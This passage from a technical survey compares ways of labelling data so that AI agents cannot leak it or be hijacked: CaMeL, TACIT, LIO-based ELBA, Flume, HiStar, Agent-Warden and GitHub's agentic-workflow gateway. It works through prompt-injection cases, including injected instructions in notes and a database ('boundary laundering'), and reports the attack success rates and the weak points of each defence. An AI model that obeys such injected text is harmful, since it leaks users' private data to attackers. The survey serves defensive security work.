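2. The page passes untrusted text to the policy, and the browser wraps the function's output in a `TrustedHTML` object.
3. The site's Content Security Policy, a list of rules that the server usually sends with the page, tells the browser to reject plain strings at the dangerous functions.
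4. The same rules can list the names of permitted policies. If a script tries to create a policy with any other name, the browser raises an error.

MDN's *TrustedHTML* explains that scripts can't call a constructor for a `TrustedHTML` object or change its value, so they can create one only through a policy. The objects also can't move between windows. In W3C TAG's *Trusted Types*, a design review by the consortium's architecture group, the designers say they wanted to stop other windows, which might show other sites, from sending trusted objects in.

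If code changes the text of a script element without supplying a trusted value, the browser treats the text as untrusted and checks it again before running it. Rails, by contrast, kept the trusted mark after unfamiliar changes.

As Chromium's developers prepared to release the feature, Vogelheim (2019) argued in *Intent to Ship* that it would shrink the attack surface from potentially a site's whole code base to a handful of policies. Chrome and Edge have supported it since 2020, according to Website Spec, and the latest versions of all major browsers have since February 2026.

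The browser guarantees that text has been through a policy, but not that the policy makes it safe. A policy that returns its input unchanged would turn an attacker's text into a valid `TrustedHTML` object, much as a careless pattern does in Perl. The designers considered the name "validated" instead of "trusted" but did not find it precise enough either. Developers can also define a default policy, which the browser applies to any plain string that reaches a protected function. MDN recommends this only while developers are converting a site's old code, since a lenient default would let such strings through everywhere.

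The list of permitted policies does not restrict which scripts can use an existing policy. Any script that obtains the policy object can pass text to it, so developers have to keep a permissive policy away from code that shouldn't have it. Vogelheim describes the problem as developers forgetting to clean input in some part of their application, which is a narrower threat than a hostile plugin.

An agent could use the same pattern for labels. Only the mail tool's registered labelling function could create labels for emails, and a formatting plugin could not give the sales figures a wider set of readers. In a web page, the browser keeps the list and performs the checks in its own code, which scripts on the page can't modify, but a Python agent's list of registered functions would be an object in the same process as the plugins, so they could change it.

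## Languages and interpreters that stop code from forging labels

Some languages, unlike Python, let a programmer hide a function or value from the rest of the program, and so decide which code can create a label or open a labelled value.

### Sealers and unsealers

Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, proposed doing this with a pair of functions:

1. A module calls a built-in function, `Createseal`, which returns two new functions, `Seal` and `Unseal`. Every call returns a different pair.
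2. The module passes a value to `Seal` and gets back a sealed object.
3. Other code can store the sealed object and pass it around, but any attempt to look inside causes an error.
4. `Unseal` returns the original value if the matching `Seal` produced the object. Otherwise it causes an error.

Suppose the mail tool seals each email together with its label and shares `Unseal` only with the policy check. A formatting plugin can't add Marco to the readers of Priya's email, because it can't open the sealed object. It can't forge a labelled email either, because `Unseal` rejects anything the plugin builds itself. It also can't swap labels between emails, because each label is sealed in the same object as its text.

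Morris points out that the pair provides two separate kinds of protection. Keeping `Seal` private provides authentication, because whoever opens the object knows which module made it, while keeping `Unseal` private limits access to the contents. If everyone has `Unseal`, the seal works like a trademark, which anyone can inspect but only its owner can apply. That would be enough for a label about trust. If everyone has `Seal` and only one module has `Unseal`, the contents stay secret but are not authenticated.

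A programmer can verify these guarantees by reading only the part of the program that can reach the two functions. This helps meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse, although the language must also work correctly.

Sealers are a standard pattern in object-capability languages, where code can act only on objects to which it holds a reference. In Monte, one such language, an unsealer opens only what its own sealer has sealed, according to the documentation page *Brands*. Spritely Institute's *Sealers* describes a library with a third function, which checks whether an object has the right seal without opening it. The library's documentation compares sealers to public-key cryptography, though they use no cryptography. CHERI processors can seal a pointer in hardware, turning it into an opaque token, according to CHERIoT's *introducing sealed types* (2025).

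### LIO: reading raises the label

A plugin can't format an email's text while the email is sealed. But if the plugin gets `Unseal`, it can read the sales figures in the email and pass them on without a label. LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, lets the plugin open the email and then restricts what the plugin can do next.

LIO keeps a current label for the running computation (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, 2012). This label covers every ordinary value the code can use. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) contrasts this coarse approach with most language-based systems, which label each value separately. LIO also has a wrapper type, `Labeled`, for values that need their own label, and ordinary code can't open the wrapper directly.

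Let L be the current label, C the clearance (an upper limit on L), and l the label of a wrapped value. LIO then applies two rules:

- To open the value, code calls `unlabel`, which replaces L with L ⊔ l. The call fails unless L ⊔ l ⊑ C.
- To create a value with label l, code calls `label`, which fails unless L ⊑ l ⊑ C.

Writing to a file or channel labelled l also requires L ⊑ l.

Suppose a plugin starts with the current label {Alex, Priya, Marco} and opens Priya's email, whose readers are {Alex, Priya}. The current label becomes {Alex, Priya}. If the plugin then tries to create a copy that Marco may read, `label` fails because the new label would be less restrictive than the current one. Immutable objects do not prevent such copies. LIO lets any code create labels, but they cannot be less restrictive than the labels of the data that code has already read.

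Code needs a privilege to loosen a label. A privilege is a value, so a developer can give it to one declassification function and keep it from plugins. The formal proofs by Stefan and colleagues don't cover code that uses privileges.

The current label also handles implicit flows, since it stays raised whichever branch the program takes. An exception could still reveal which branch ran, so LIO labels each exception with the current label when code throws it, and code that catches it takes on that label. A program can also leak one bit by running forever if a secret has a certain value. LIO doesn't detect that leak, but a low clearance prevents it by stopping the program from opening the secret.

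A computation can call `toLabeled` to keep its label from rising with everything it reads. `toLabeled` runs part of the work separately and returns the result inside a `Labeled` wrapper. The outer computation's label rises only if it opens the result.

### What Safe Haskell adds

LIO is an ordinary Haskell library that relies on the language's types for protection. A Haskell function's type shows whether it can have side effects, such as writing a file. Ordinary input and output has the type `IO`, while LIO provides its own type, whose operations check labels first. Only LIO's code has access to the constructor that turns an `IO` action into an LIO action, so untrusted code can't use it to skip the checks.

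Haskell has loopholes, though. The function `unsafePerformIO` disguises an action with side effects as a pure computation. Template Haskell, a feature for generating code, can reach constructors that a module keeps private. Safe Haskell, a mode of the Haskell compiler GHC, closes both loopholes. According to GHC's *Safe Haskell*, code compiled in this mode can't examine or create values using constructors that a module keeps private. The code also can't pass off foreign functions, which are written in another language, as pure, because it can import them only with the type `IO`.

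Safe code may import only modules that GHC considers trusted. Some libraries need unsafe features internally, so an author can mark a module `Trustworthy`, and GHC does not check the claim. By default, GHC accepts this mark from any author. A stricter setting accepts such modules only from packages that the person running the compiler has chosen to trust. A developer who compiles hostile code should turn this setting on.

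Safe Haskell does not protect compilation itself. A source file can make GHC run another program as a preprocessor, and that program could attack the computer or alter the source code before GHC checks it. An agent that compiles model-written Haskell therefore also needs a sandbox around the compiler.

### Applying LIO to agents that write code

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses these features to control agents that act by writing programs. Its system, ELBA, adds an `agent` function to Haskell. When a program calls it, ELBA sends a model the prompt, the available functions and the type the answer must have. The model writes a Haskell program, and the compiler checks it against that type. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Otherwise ELBA runs the program.

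One test used a hidden constructor to protect provenance while an agent compiled bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The model could sort and filter entries but not invent them. None of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a web search tool.

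For information-flow control, Zhou and colleagues used LIO unchanged. The compiler ensures that the agent's program acts only through LIO, and LIO checks the labels while the program runs. If a program reads a web page and then calls a function that requires the user's level of trust, LIO stops it. A program can start a sub-agent inside `toLabeled`. The sub-agent can read untrusted text and still call the tools that its raised label permits, whereas the isolated second model in FIDES has no tools.

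Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack part of AgentDojo. The four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worst case by making the sub-agents carry out the attacker's instructions. In 735 runs per model, 16–42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

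Zhou and colleagues proved that if a guarantee from Haskell's types holds for ordinary programs, it also holds for programs that call agents. They note that Safe Haskell can rule out the known loopholes in agent-generated code.

### CaMeL: labels kept by the interpreter

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the labels where the model's program cannot refer to them. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a privileged model sees the user's request, but none of the data that tools return, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. To extract something from untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model that has no tools.

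Python doesn't run the program directly. CaMeL's own interpreter reads it and carries out each step, recording where every value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call this metadata "capabilities", but it consists of labels, not unforgeable references. Alex's request to send Marco a summary of Priya's email might produce this program:

```python
mail = find_email(sender="Priya")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", mail)
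send_email(recipient="Marco", body=summary)
```

The interpreter tracks that `summary` comes from `mail`, so it labels both with the readers {Alex, Priya}. Before calling `send_email`, it checks the policy and finds that Marco is not one of those readers. Nothing in the program represents a label, so the program can't change one.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal for separating the two models. Under that proposal, an attacker couldn't choose which tools the agent called but could still influence the data passed to them. For example, if the agent had to find Bob's address in meeting notes, an instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's policy check can catch this because the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. Users still have to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that people asked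 to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues reproduce CaMeL's 2025 results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed between 63% and 81% of tasks, depending on the suite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.4% of travel tasks and about half of the tasks in each of the other suites.

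### CaMeL on newer models and with several agents

Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL again on 2026 models, using the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite. The table gives the number completed when there was no attack:

| Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
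| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Enforcing policies cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by more than half with every model. ELBA did better with policies, but each system enforced its own, so the results don't isolate the effect of the language. ELBA also took about three times as long, because it calls the model again after reading data, while CaMeL writes one program at the start.

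CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator used two CaMeL-protected agents, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction to email the details to an outside address as well.

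The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted user instruction, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

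Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it reaches that agent. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual agents used boundary laundering. The researchers enforced no data policies in these tests, so the results show only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

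CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. Tool authors must also describe the exact structure of each tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process the output before anyone has seen it.

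*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the Python subset with a small special-purpose language that has bounded loops and simple conditions. It argues that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and reflection make a program hard to analyse before it runs.

### TACIT: functions that cannot leak

TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, checks the agent's program before running it. The agent writes in Scala 3, which has an experimental feature called capture checking that records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A capability is an unforgeable reference to something like a file or a network connection. A function with no capabilities is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write, print or send anything.

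TACIT puts secret data in a `Classified` wrapper. The agent can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which returns the result in a new wrapper:

```scala
val mail = readClassified("priya.txt")
val start = mail.map(text => text.take(200))       // accepted
mail.map(text => { outbox.write(text); text })     // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function uses `outbox`, so the program never runs. Getting the bare text out of the wrapper requires a special permission that the agent doesn't have.

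If the agent prints a classified value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model sees only `Classified(****)`. The agent can also ask a separate, trusted model on the user's machine to summarise classified text, and the summary comes back as a classified value. This makes the system useful even if the agent's main model, which may run in the cloud, is the attacker.

As in Haskell, the language needs a safe mode. TACIT's safe mode bars the agent's code from using unchecked type casts or reflection, either of which could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. Safe mode can't rule out exceptions, since even a division by zero causes one. TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which a program can wrap like any other.

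### TACIT's test results

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project containing secret files. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain secrets, directly or by posing as someone with authority. They ran everything with the secrets in wrappers and again with them as plain text.

| Model and form of the secrets | Injection trials without a leak (of 120) | Malicious requests without a leak (of 11) | Ordinary tasks completed |
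|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | 120 | 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | 120 | 9 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | 120 | 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain text | 117 | 3 | 88.3% |

The wrapper helped most when the user was the attacker, because both models resisted nearly all the injections even without it. The test checked the agent's output for secrets, so it would not have detected leaks through timing, which TACIT does not try to prevent.

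Writing Scala did little harm to ordinary performance. On a customer service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher writing Scala than making normal tool calls. At most 7.93% of any model's programs there needed another attempt after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with the two models from CaMeL's 2025 evaluation. The benchmark counted one successful attack, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four suites, including 53% against 81% in the office suite. TACIT did far better on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 64%. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task completion comparable, a description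 that favors TACIT.

### TACIT compared with CaMeL

Odersky and colleagues list four differences between the systems:

1. TACIT can require a piece of code to be pure, so that classified content can't escape through it. CaMeL has no equivalent.
2. CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions or use recursion, but TACIT's can.
3. CaMeL loses its labels once a value enters a model's conversation as text. TACIT keeps classified content wrapped, so it never enters the main model's conversation.
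4. TACIT checks capabilities before the program runs, while CaMeL applies policies during the run. The two approaches could work together, and the researchers suggest adding run-time checks to TACIT's library later.

CaMeL's privileged model doesn't see tool output while it plans, so text is at risk of losing its label mainly when it goes into a later conversation or to another agent. Boundary laundering shows that labels are lost this way.

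CaMeL has advantages that the list leaves out. Its program is fixed before any untrusted data arrives, so an injected instruction can't add a tool call. At most, the data can determine which planned branch runs. TACIT's agent, however, reads unclassified text as it works and may follow instructions in it, as long as the resulting code passes the compiler. If the agent has permission to delete a file, instructions in a stranger's email could cause it to delete that file.

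CaMeL's labels also carry more information than TACIT's `Classified`, which only separates secret data from the rest. A CaMeL label can name a value's source and permitted readers, so a policy can let Priya receive the sales figures and refuse Marco. To get the same result in TACIT, a developer would have to add a sending function that checks the recipient, and that function would become part of the trusted library.

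### What each system has to trust

| System | What must work correctly | Code outside the checked language | Limits on the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA with LIO | GHC, LIO and every `Trustworthy` module in use | Safe Haskell allows foreign functions only as `IO`, which LIO code can't run | Reading restricted data limits later writes |
| CaMeL | The custom interpreter, the Python beneath it and the policies | Tools are Python functions that the interpreter calls but does not check | No function definitions or recursion, and a plan fixed in advance |
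| TACIT | The Scala compiler and runtime, the capability library and the local model | Type checks don't cover external commands, only a list of permitted ones | No reflection or unchecked casts, and only pure functions on classified data |

None of these systems fully meets Anderson's size requirement. GHC and the Scala compiler are large programs. CaMeL's interpreter handles a much smaller language, but it runs on the same Python core whose size led Stinner to abandon pysandbox. CaMeL is less exposed than pysandbox was, because the agent's program can reach that core only through the operations the interpreter provides.

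The evidence for the compilers also differs. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a soundness argument. TACIT's library also has a counterpart to `Trustworthy` that lets a programmer mark a module as safe without the compiler checking it. One mistake in such a module could leak classified data.

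These protections apply to programs written in the checked language, usually the ones the model writes. GHC's guide shows how to confine a third-party plugin in the same way, but the plugin must be written in Haskell and compile in safe mode. Most agent plugins are written in Python or JavaScript. If a developer connects one to CaMeL as a tool and runs it in the interpreter's process, the plugin shares memory with the labels, as it would in the Agent Framework.

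## Keeping labels outside the process that handles the data

A plugin can't change a label that isn't in its memory. A developer can therefore let the plugin, or the whole agent, hold the data while a separate component holds the label. Suppose Alex's formatting plugin has the text of Priya's sales email, and another component has the label that allows only Alex and Priya to read it. If the plugin tries to send the text to Marco, the other component checks the label, which the plugin can't edit to add Marco, and blocks the message.

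The governed code can also hold only a handle, a name that stands for the data, while a separate component holds the data. The FIDES variable store gives the model handles, but every tool in the process can still access the store. In an agent's long-term memory, a layer that the agent doesn't control can keep each item's lineage.

Designers have put the component that keeps the labels beside the program, in another process, in the operating system's kernel, or in another container. Moving it farther from the governed code makes the labels harder to tamper with, but it can then monitor less of what that code does with the data.

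### Beside the program: a shadow virtual machine

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mystra*, describe a taint tracker that keeps its marks in a "shadow virtual machine" running alongside an ordinary JavaScript or Python interpreter. It has four parts:

- The shadow stack has a frame for each function call in progress, with the marks on the call's arguments and intermediate values.
- The shadow heap stores the marks on object properties, indexed by the object's address and the property's name.
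- The provenance graph links each new mark to the marks it came from, so that a developer can trace an alert back to its source.
- A set of named stores keeps marks that must outlast a single call, such as the mark on data that a program has written to a file.

The interpreter notifies the shadow machine when an operation starts and when it ends, and the shadow machine then updates the marks according to a list of rules. For example, the rule for joining strings marks the result if any part has a mark.

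Zhang and colleagues' tool, Shar, keeps the graph and the named stores outside the memory that the JavaScript engine manages for a program's own objects, so a program can't change them by assigning to a property, the way Python code can change the Agent Framework's labels. But the marks are still in the same process, where native code, or code that exploits an engine bug, could reach them. The researchers built Shar to find software vulnerabilities, not to confine hostile code, and it doesn't track implicit flows.

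Shar detected 471 of 493 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, or 95.5%, and raised no alerts on 141 patched packages. Programs took 1.85 times as long to run under Shar as under ordinary Node.js. They took about 42 times as long under an older tracker that rewrites the source code before running it.

In 16 of the 22 missed cases, a library broke a marked value into new pieces that no longer had the mark. Splitting a string can have the same effect. Shar also loses marks when data passes through a database. In a test on n8n, a workflow platform, it followed an attacker's input into the database but couldn't connect it to the later step that read the input back and ran it as code. That run also produced two false alarms, so the clean result on patched packages doesn't hold for large applications.

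### A separate process: Flume

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presents Flume, a system for Linux and OpenBSD that keeps labels in a reference monitor running as its own process. On Linux, a small kernel module stops confined programs from making most system calls, the requests by which a program opens a file or starts another program. A confined program must instead send these requests to the monitor, which checks the labels and carries out the permitted operations for the program.

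A Flume label is a set of tags, and a tag is a token with no built-in meaning. Each process p has a secrecy label S(p) and an integrity label I(p). It may send data to a process q only if

S(p) ⊆ S(q) and I(q) ⊆ I(p)

In Flume, one process can send data to another only if the receiver already has all the sender's secrecy tags and the sender has all the receiver's integrity tags. Files follow the same rule, and their labels can't change after creation. Flume treats the network as a process with empty secrecy and integrity labels, so a process with a secrecy tag can't send anything to it.

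If the tag s marks Priya's sales figures, the formatting plugin has to add s to its secrecy label before it can read them. It then can't write to the network or to any file that lacks s.

A process needs a capability to change its labels. For a tag t, the capability t+ lets a process add the tag, and t− lets it remove the tag. The process that creates a tag receives both. Priya's trusted program could give s+ to everyone and keep s− for itself, so any process could read the figures but only that program could release them.

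Flume also prevents labels from leaking information. A process must request each change to its own label, because a label that changed automatically when a message arrived would reveal something about the message. When a message between processes breaks the flow rule, Flume drops it without reporting an error.

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a wiki whose 91,000 lines of Python checked read permissions in 41 places. In their version, a trusted program of about 1,000 lines starts a new process for each web request and gives it labels that match the user's permissions. Two known bugs that bypassed the permission checks remained in the wiki's code but no longer exposed private pages.

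The wiki loads third-party plugins into its own process, as many agents do. Flume can't prevent a plugin from interfering with the wiki code around it, but it can control which plugins the process loads. If the process must keep a certain integrity tag, it can't read any file without that tag, including a plugin's code. The wiki can therefore guarantee that no unapproved plugin helped produce a page.

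Flume added 35 to 286 microseconds to most system calls. A wiki running on Flume served 43% fewer page reads per second and 34% fewer writes. That is a large slowdown for a busy website, but it would affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model much less. Flume also depends on the whole Linux kernel, and a bug that gives an attacker superuser rights defeats it.

### A kernel built around labels: HiStar

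In 2006, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues reduced the amount of trusted code by writing a new operating system, which they describe in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*. HiStar's kernel has fewer than 16,000 lines and keeps a label on every thread, block of memory and other kernel object. Everything else, including most of the Unix-like environment that programs see, runs as untrusted code.

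A HiStar label assigns a taint level from 0 to 3 in each of many categories, with 1 as the usual default. Information may flow from an object labelled L₁ to one labelled L₂ only if

L₁(c) ≤ L₂(c) for every category c

In HiStar, a thread may raise its own label, up to a limit, to read more restricted data. The thread that creates a category owns it, so the kernel ignores that category when it checks the thread's actions. HiStar has no superuser who can override these checks.

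The researchers' example is ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code, which has to read private files but must not leak them. A 110-line program creates a category v and starts the scanner at level 3 in v. The network is at level 1, so neither the scanner nor any program the scanner starts can send anything to it. Only the small program, which owns v, can pass the scanner's verdict to the user. An agent that reads confidential email poses much the same problem, because nobody can review everything it might do.

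Scanning a 100 MB file took 18.7 seconds on both Linux and HiStar, with or without HiStar's isolation. Compiling the HiStar kernel took 6.2 seconds on HiStar and 4.7 on Linux. Starting a program through the standard Unix calls took 1.35 milliseconds on HiStar and 0.18 on Linux, because HiStar needed 317 low-level calls. HiStar's designers later moved part of the enforcement into hardware with tagged memory.

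Neither system can stop covert timing channels. A process that has read a secret can vary its use of the processor, and another process can infer the secret from the delays. Zeldovich and colleagues write that they do not know how to solve this problem.

### Kernel marks for agents: Agent-Warden

Developers who want to keep ordinary Linux can add tracking to its kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agent-Warden* with eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks each program, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. The researchers assume that the agent may be compromised but has no kernel privileges, so it can't alter the labels.

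Each process or file either has a mark, meaning that it is connected to the agent, or has none. The agent's own process starts with the mark, which then spreads by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. A marked process passes the mark to any regular file it writes to.
3. A process that reads a marked file gets the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent process gets the mark.

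The mark is attached to the kernel's record of the file rather than its name, so it survives renaming. In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse, a logging tool that records what an agent's own software reports, could not trace the activity past the file. Agent-Warden connected the reader to the agent in all 30 runs for each combination of two storage methods and two machines. Every run followed the same scripted steps, so the results don't show how well the tracking works against a process that tries to evade it.

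On a workload that created processes and files in quick succession, the slowdown ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%. The lowest figure had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is not a measurable slowdown. Agent-Warden avoids much of Flume's overhead because it observes operations without ever blocking them. It updates a mark inside the kernel and leaves the rest of the analysis for later.

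Agent-Warden doesn't track data that moves through memory-mapped files, pipes, sockets or the network. It also loses a file's mark if the machine restarts, or if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its record of the file. The fourth rule marks too much, since a parent process may never have used its child's output.

A single mark can't distinguish Priya's email from Marco's, and everything the agent writes carries the same mark. The mark can help an investigator find out what an agent touched, but a policy check needs more information to decide who may read a particular file.

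### A separate container: GitHub's gateway

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents for code repository tasks such as sorting bug reports or reviewing proposed changes. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to GitHub's *actions Archives* (2026). The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a job normally shares one trust domain, so a misled agent could read passwords and interfere with tool servers.

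GitHub now divides the job among containers, which are groups of processes that the kernel isolates from each other. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may run any code inside an untrusted container, including the agent's. The main parts are:

- The agent container runs the agent, its shell commands and the programs it writes.
- A firewall container lets the agent connect only to approved addresses.
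- A proxy container holds the access key for the language model, so the agent can query the model without having the key.
- The gateway container connects the agent to its MCP tool servers. It starts these servers in containers of their own, and only the gateway has access to their credentials.

When an agent asks for the comments on an issue, the gateway handles the request as follows:

1. It forwards the request to GitHub's tool server, which returns the comments.
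2. A guard, a module written for that type of server, labels each comment. GitHub's guard knows, for example, which authors are maintainers of the repository.
3. A reference monitor compares each comment's label with the agent's.
4. The gateway removes the comments that fail, logs the removals and gives the agent the rest.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, written by the team that built this feature, sets out the monitor's rules. They are Flume's rules applied to an agent a and a resource r. The agent may read the resource only if

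S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(a) ⊆ I(r)

For writing, both relations are reversed. The monitor treats tags as strings without meaning, so it needs no information about repositories or approval to compare sets that contain `approved:myorg/web-app`. One way to express ordered levels as sets is to give each level its own tag and the tags of all lower levels. An approved item would then have the tags {unapproved, approved} and pass a check that requires {unapproved}.

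A developer who adds another data source, such as the project tracker Jira, has to write a new guard but doesn't have to change the monitor. This keeps the monitor small, in line with Anderson's third requirement. According to the gateway's documentation on pkg.go.dev, guards assign labels but never make access decisions. But the monitor bases its decision directly on the label and can't detect when a guard has labelled a stranger's comment as a maintainer's, so every guard is part of the trusted computing base.

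### Integrity levels and one comment

GitHub's guard assigns each item one of five integrity levels, listed here from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Code changes that maintainers have merged, and everything in the history of the repository's main branch, whoever wrote it |
| `approved` | Items from owners, members and collaborators, everything in private repositories, and items from trusted bots and users |
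| `unapproved` | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items from people with no connection to the repository |
| `blocked` | Items from users on a block list |

Workflow authors set the lowest integrity level the agent may see in a field named `min-integrity`. This field replaced an on-off setting on 19 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). By default, the minimum is `approved` in public repositories, and private repositories have no filter.

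Suppose Marco comments on an issue in a public repository, where GitHub classes him as a first-time contributor, and the workflow requires `approved`. His comment starts at the base level `unapproved`. GitHub documents five rules for adjusting the base level, and the gateway applies the first one that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is `none`.
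3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the level is the higher of the base level and `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is also the higher of the base level and `approved`.
5. Otherwise, the base level stands.

(The labels in these rules are the visible markers that maintainers use to organise issues on GitHub, not security labels.)

Without an approval label, only the fifth rule fits Marco's comment. It stays at `unapproved`, which is below the minimum, so the gateway removes it and the agent never reads it. With an approval label, the fourth rule gives

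max(`unapproved`, `approved`) = `approved`

and the gateway lets the item through. If someone had also added a refusal label, the second rule would apply first and the level would be `none`.

In practice, maintainers put approval labels on whole issues and proposed code changes, so the fourth rule suits an issue that Marco opened himself. A maintainer can endorse a single comment by reacting to it with a thumbs-up or a heart, if the workflow's author has turned this feature on. A thumbs-down lowers the comment to `none` by default and overrides any endorsement.

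### Where GitHub's protection stops

If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the guard labels the attacker's comments `approved`. GitHub Next acknowledges this limit. Memory protection can't remove it, because the label is correct for the account even when someone else is using it. Other parts of the system limit the damage. The agent can't write to GitHub directly, so it submits proposed changes, which the system stores until the agent has finished. Filters and a second AI agent then examine the proposals, and a separate job with write permission carries out those that pass.

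The gateway also attaches secrecy tags to data from private repositories, but it does not yet stop that data from going to an unauthorised destination. If Priya's figures are in a private repository and the agent is also allowed to post in a public one, the labels won't stop it from posting the figures there.

Some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts. A separate proxy filters the data that these steps request through GitHub's command-line tool, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. It ignores the lists of blocked and trusted users, as well as approval and refusal labels, because the system works those out later. Setup steps therefore can't get the same filtered responses as the agent in workflows that use those lists or labels, although GitHub states that they do. For example, a setup step could read a blocked user's comment that the gateway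 would withhold from the agent.

### What isolation protects and what it hides

A hostile plugin in the agent container can change anything in the agent's memory, including the conversation with the model. It can't change the guard's labels or the result of the monitor's check, because the kernel and the processor keep the containers' memory separate. To reach them, an attacker has to find a flaw in the gateway, the firewall, the container software, the kernel or the layers beneath it. The designs that keep labels in the agent's own process don't offer this protection against arbitrary code. This separation still falls short of Anderson's standard, since nobody can analyse the whole Linux kernel.

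Memory isolation doesn't ensure that the check always runs. The agent must also have no other route to the data or the outside world, which is why GitHub needs the firewall and Flume needs its kernel module.

An outside monitor can track the data entering and leaving the agent, but not how the agent combines it. Once Alex's agent has read the emails from both Priya and Marco, the monitor must block any reply to Marco because it can't determine whether the reply uses the sales figures. FIDES treats text that its model has processed just as conservatively, but it keeps separate labels for values that the model hasn't been given.

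GitHub's integrity filter avoids this problem by admitting only items that meet a minimum integrity level. If every item is at least `approved`, it doesn't matter how the agent mixes them. But the agent can't read anything below that minimum. An agent that sorts the public's bug reports has to read text from strangers, and lowering the minimum to allow this lowers it for the whole run.

The systems in this section label units of very different sizes:

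| System | What carries a label | Where the labels are | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shar | Individual values and object properties | Same process, partly outside the program's own heap | 1.85 times the running time |
| Flume | Processes and files | Separate process | 34–43% fewer wiki requests per second |
| HiStar | Threads, memory segments and other kernel objects | Kernel | None for a virus scan, about 32% more time to compile the kernel |
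| Agent-Warden | Processes and files, with a single mark | Kernel | 0.2–3.5% more running time |
| GitHub's gateway | Items that a tool returns, and the agent as a whole | Separate container | Not reported |

A developer can get finer labels from an outside monitor by dividing the work among more processes, as the Flume wiki does for each request. Alex's agent could draft the reply to Marco in a container that never receives Priya's email. The monitor would then allow the reply, but the model drafting it would lack any harmless context from her email. Each extra container also takes time to start.

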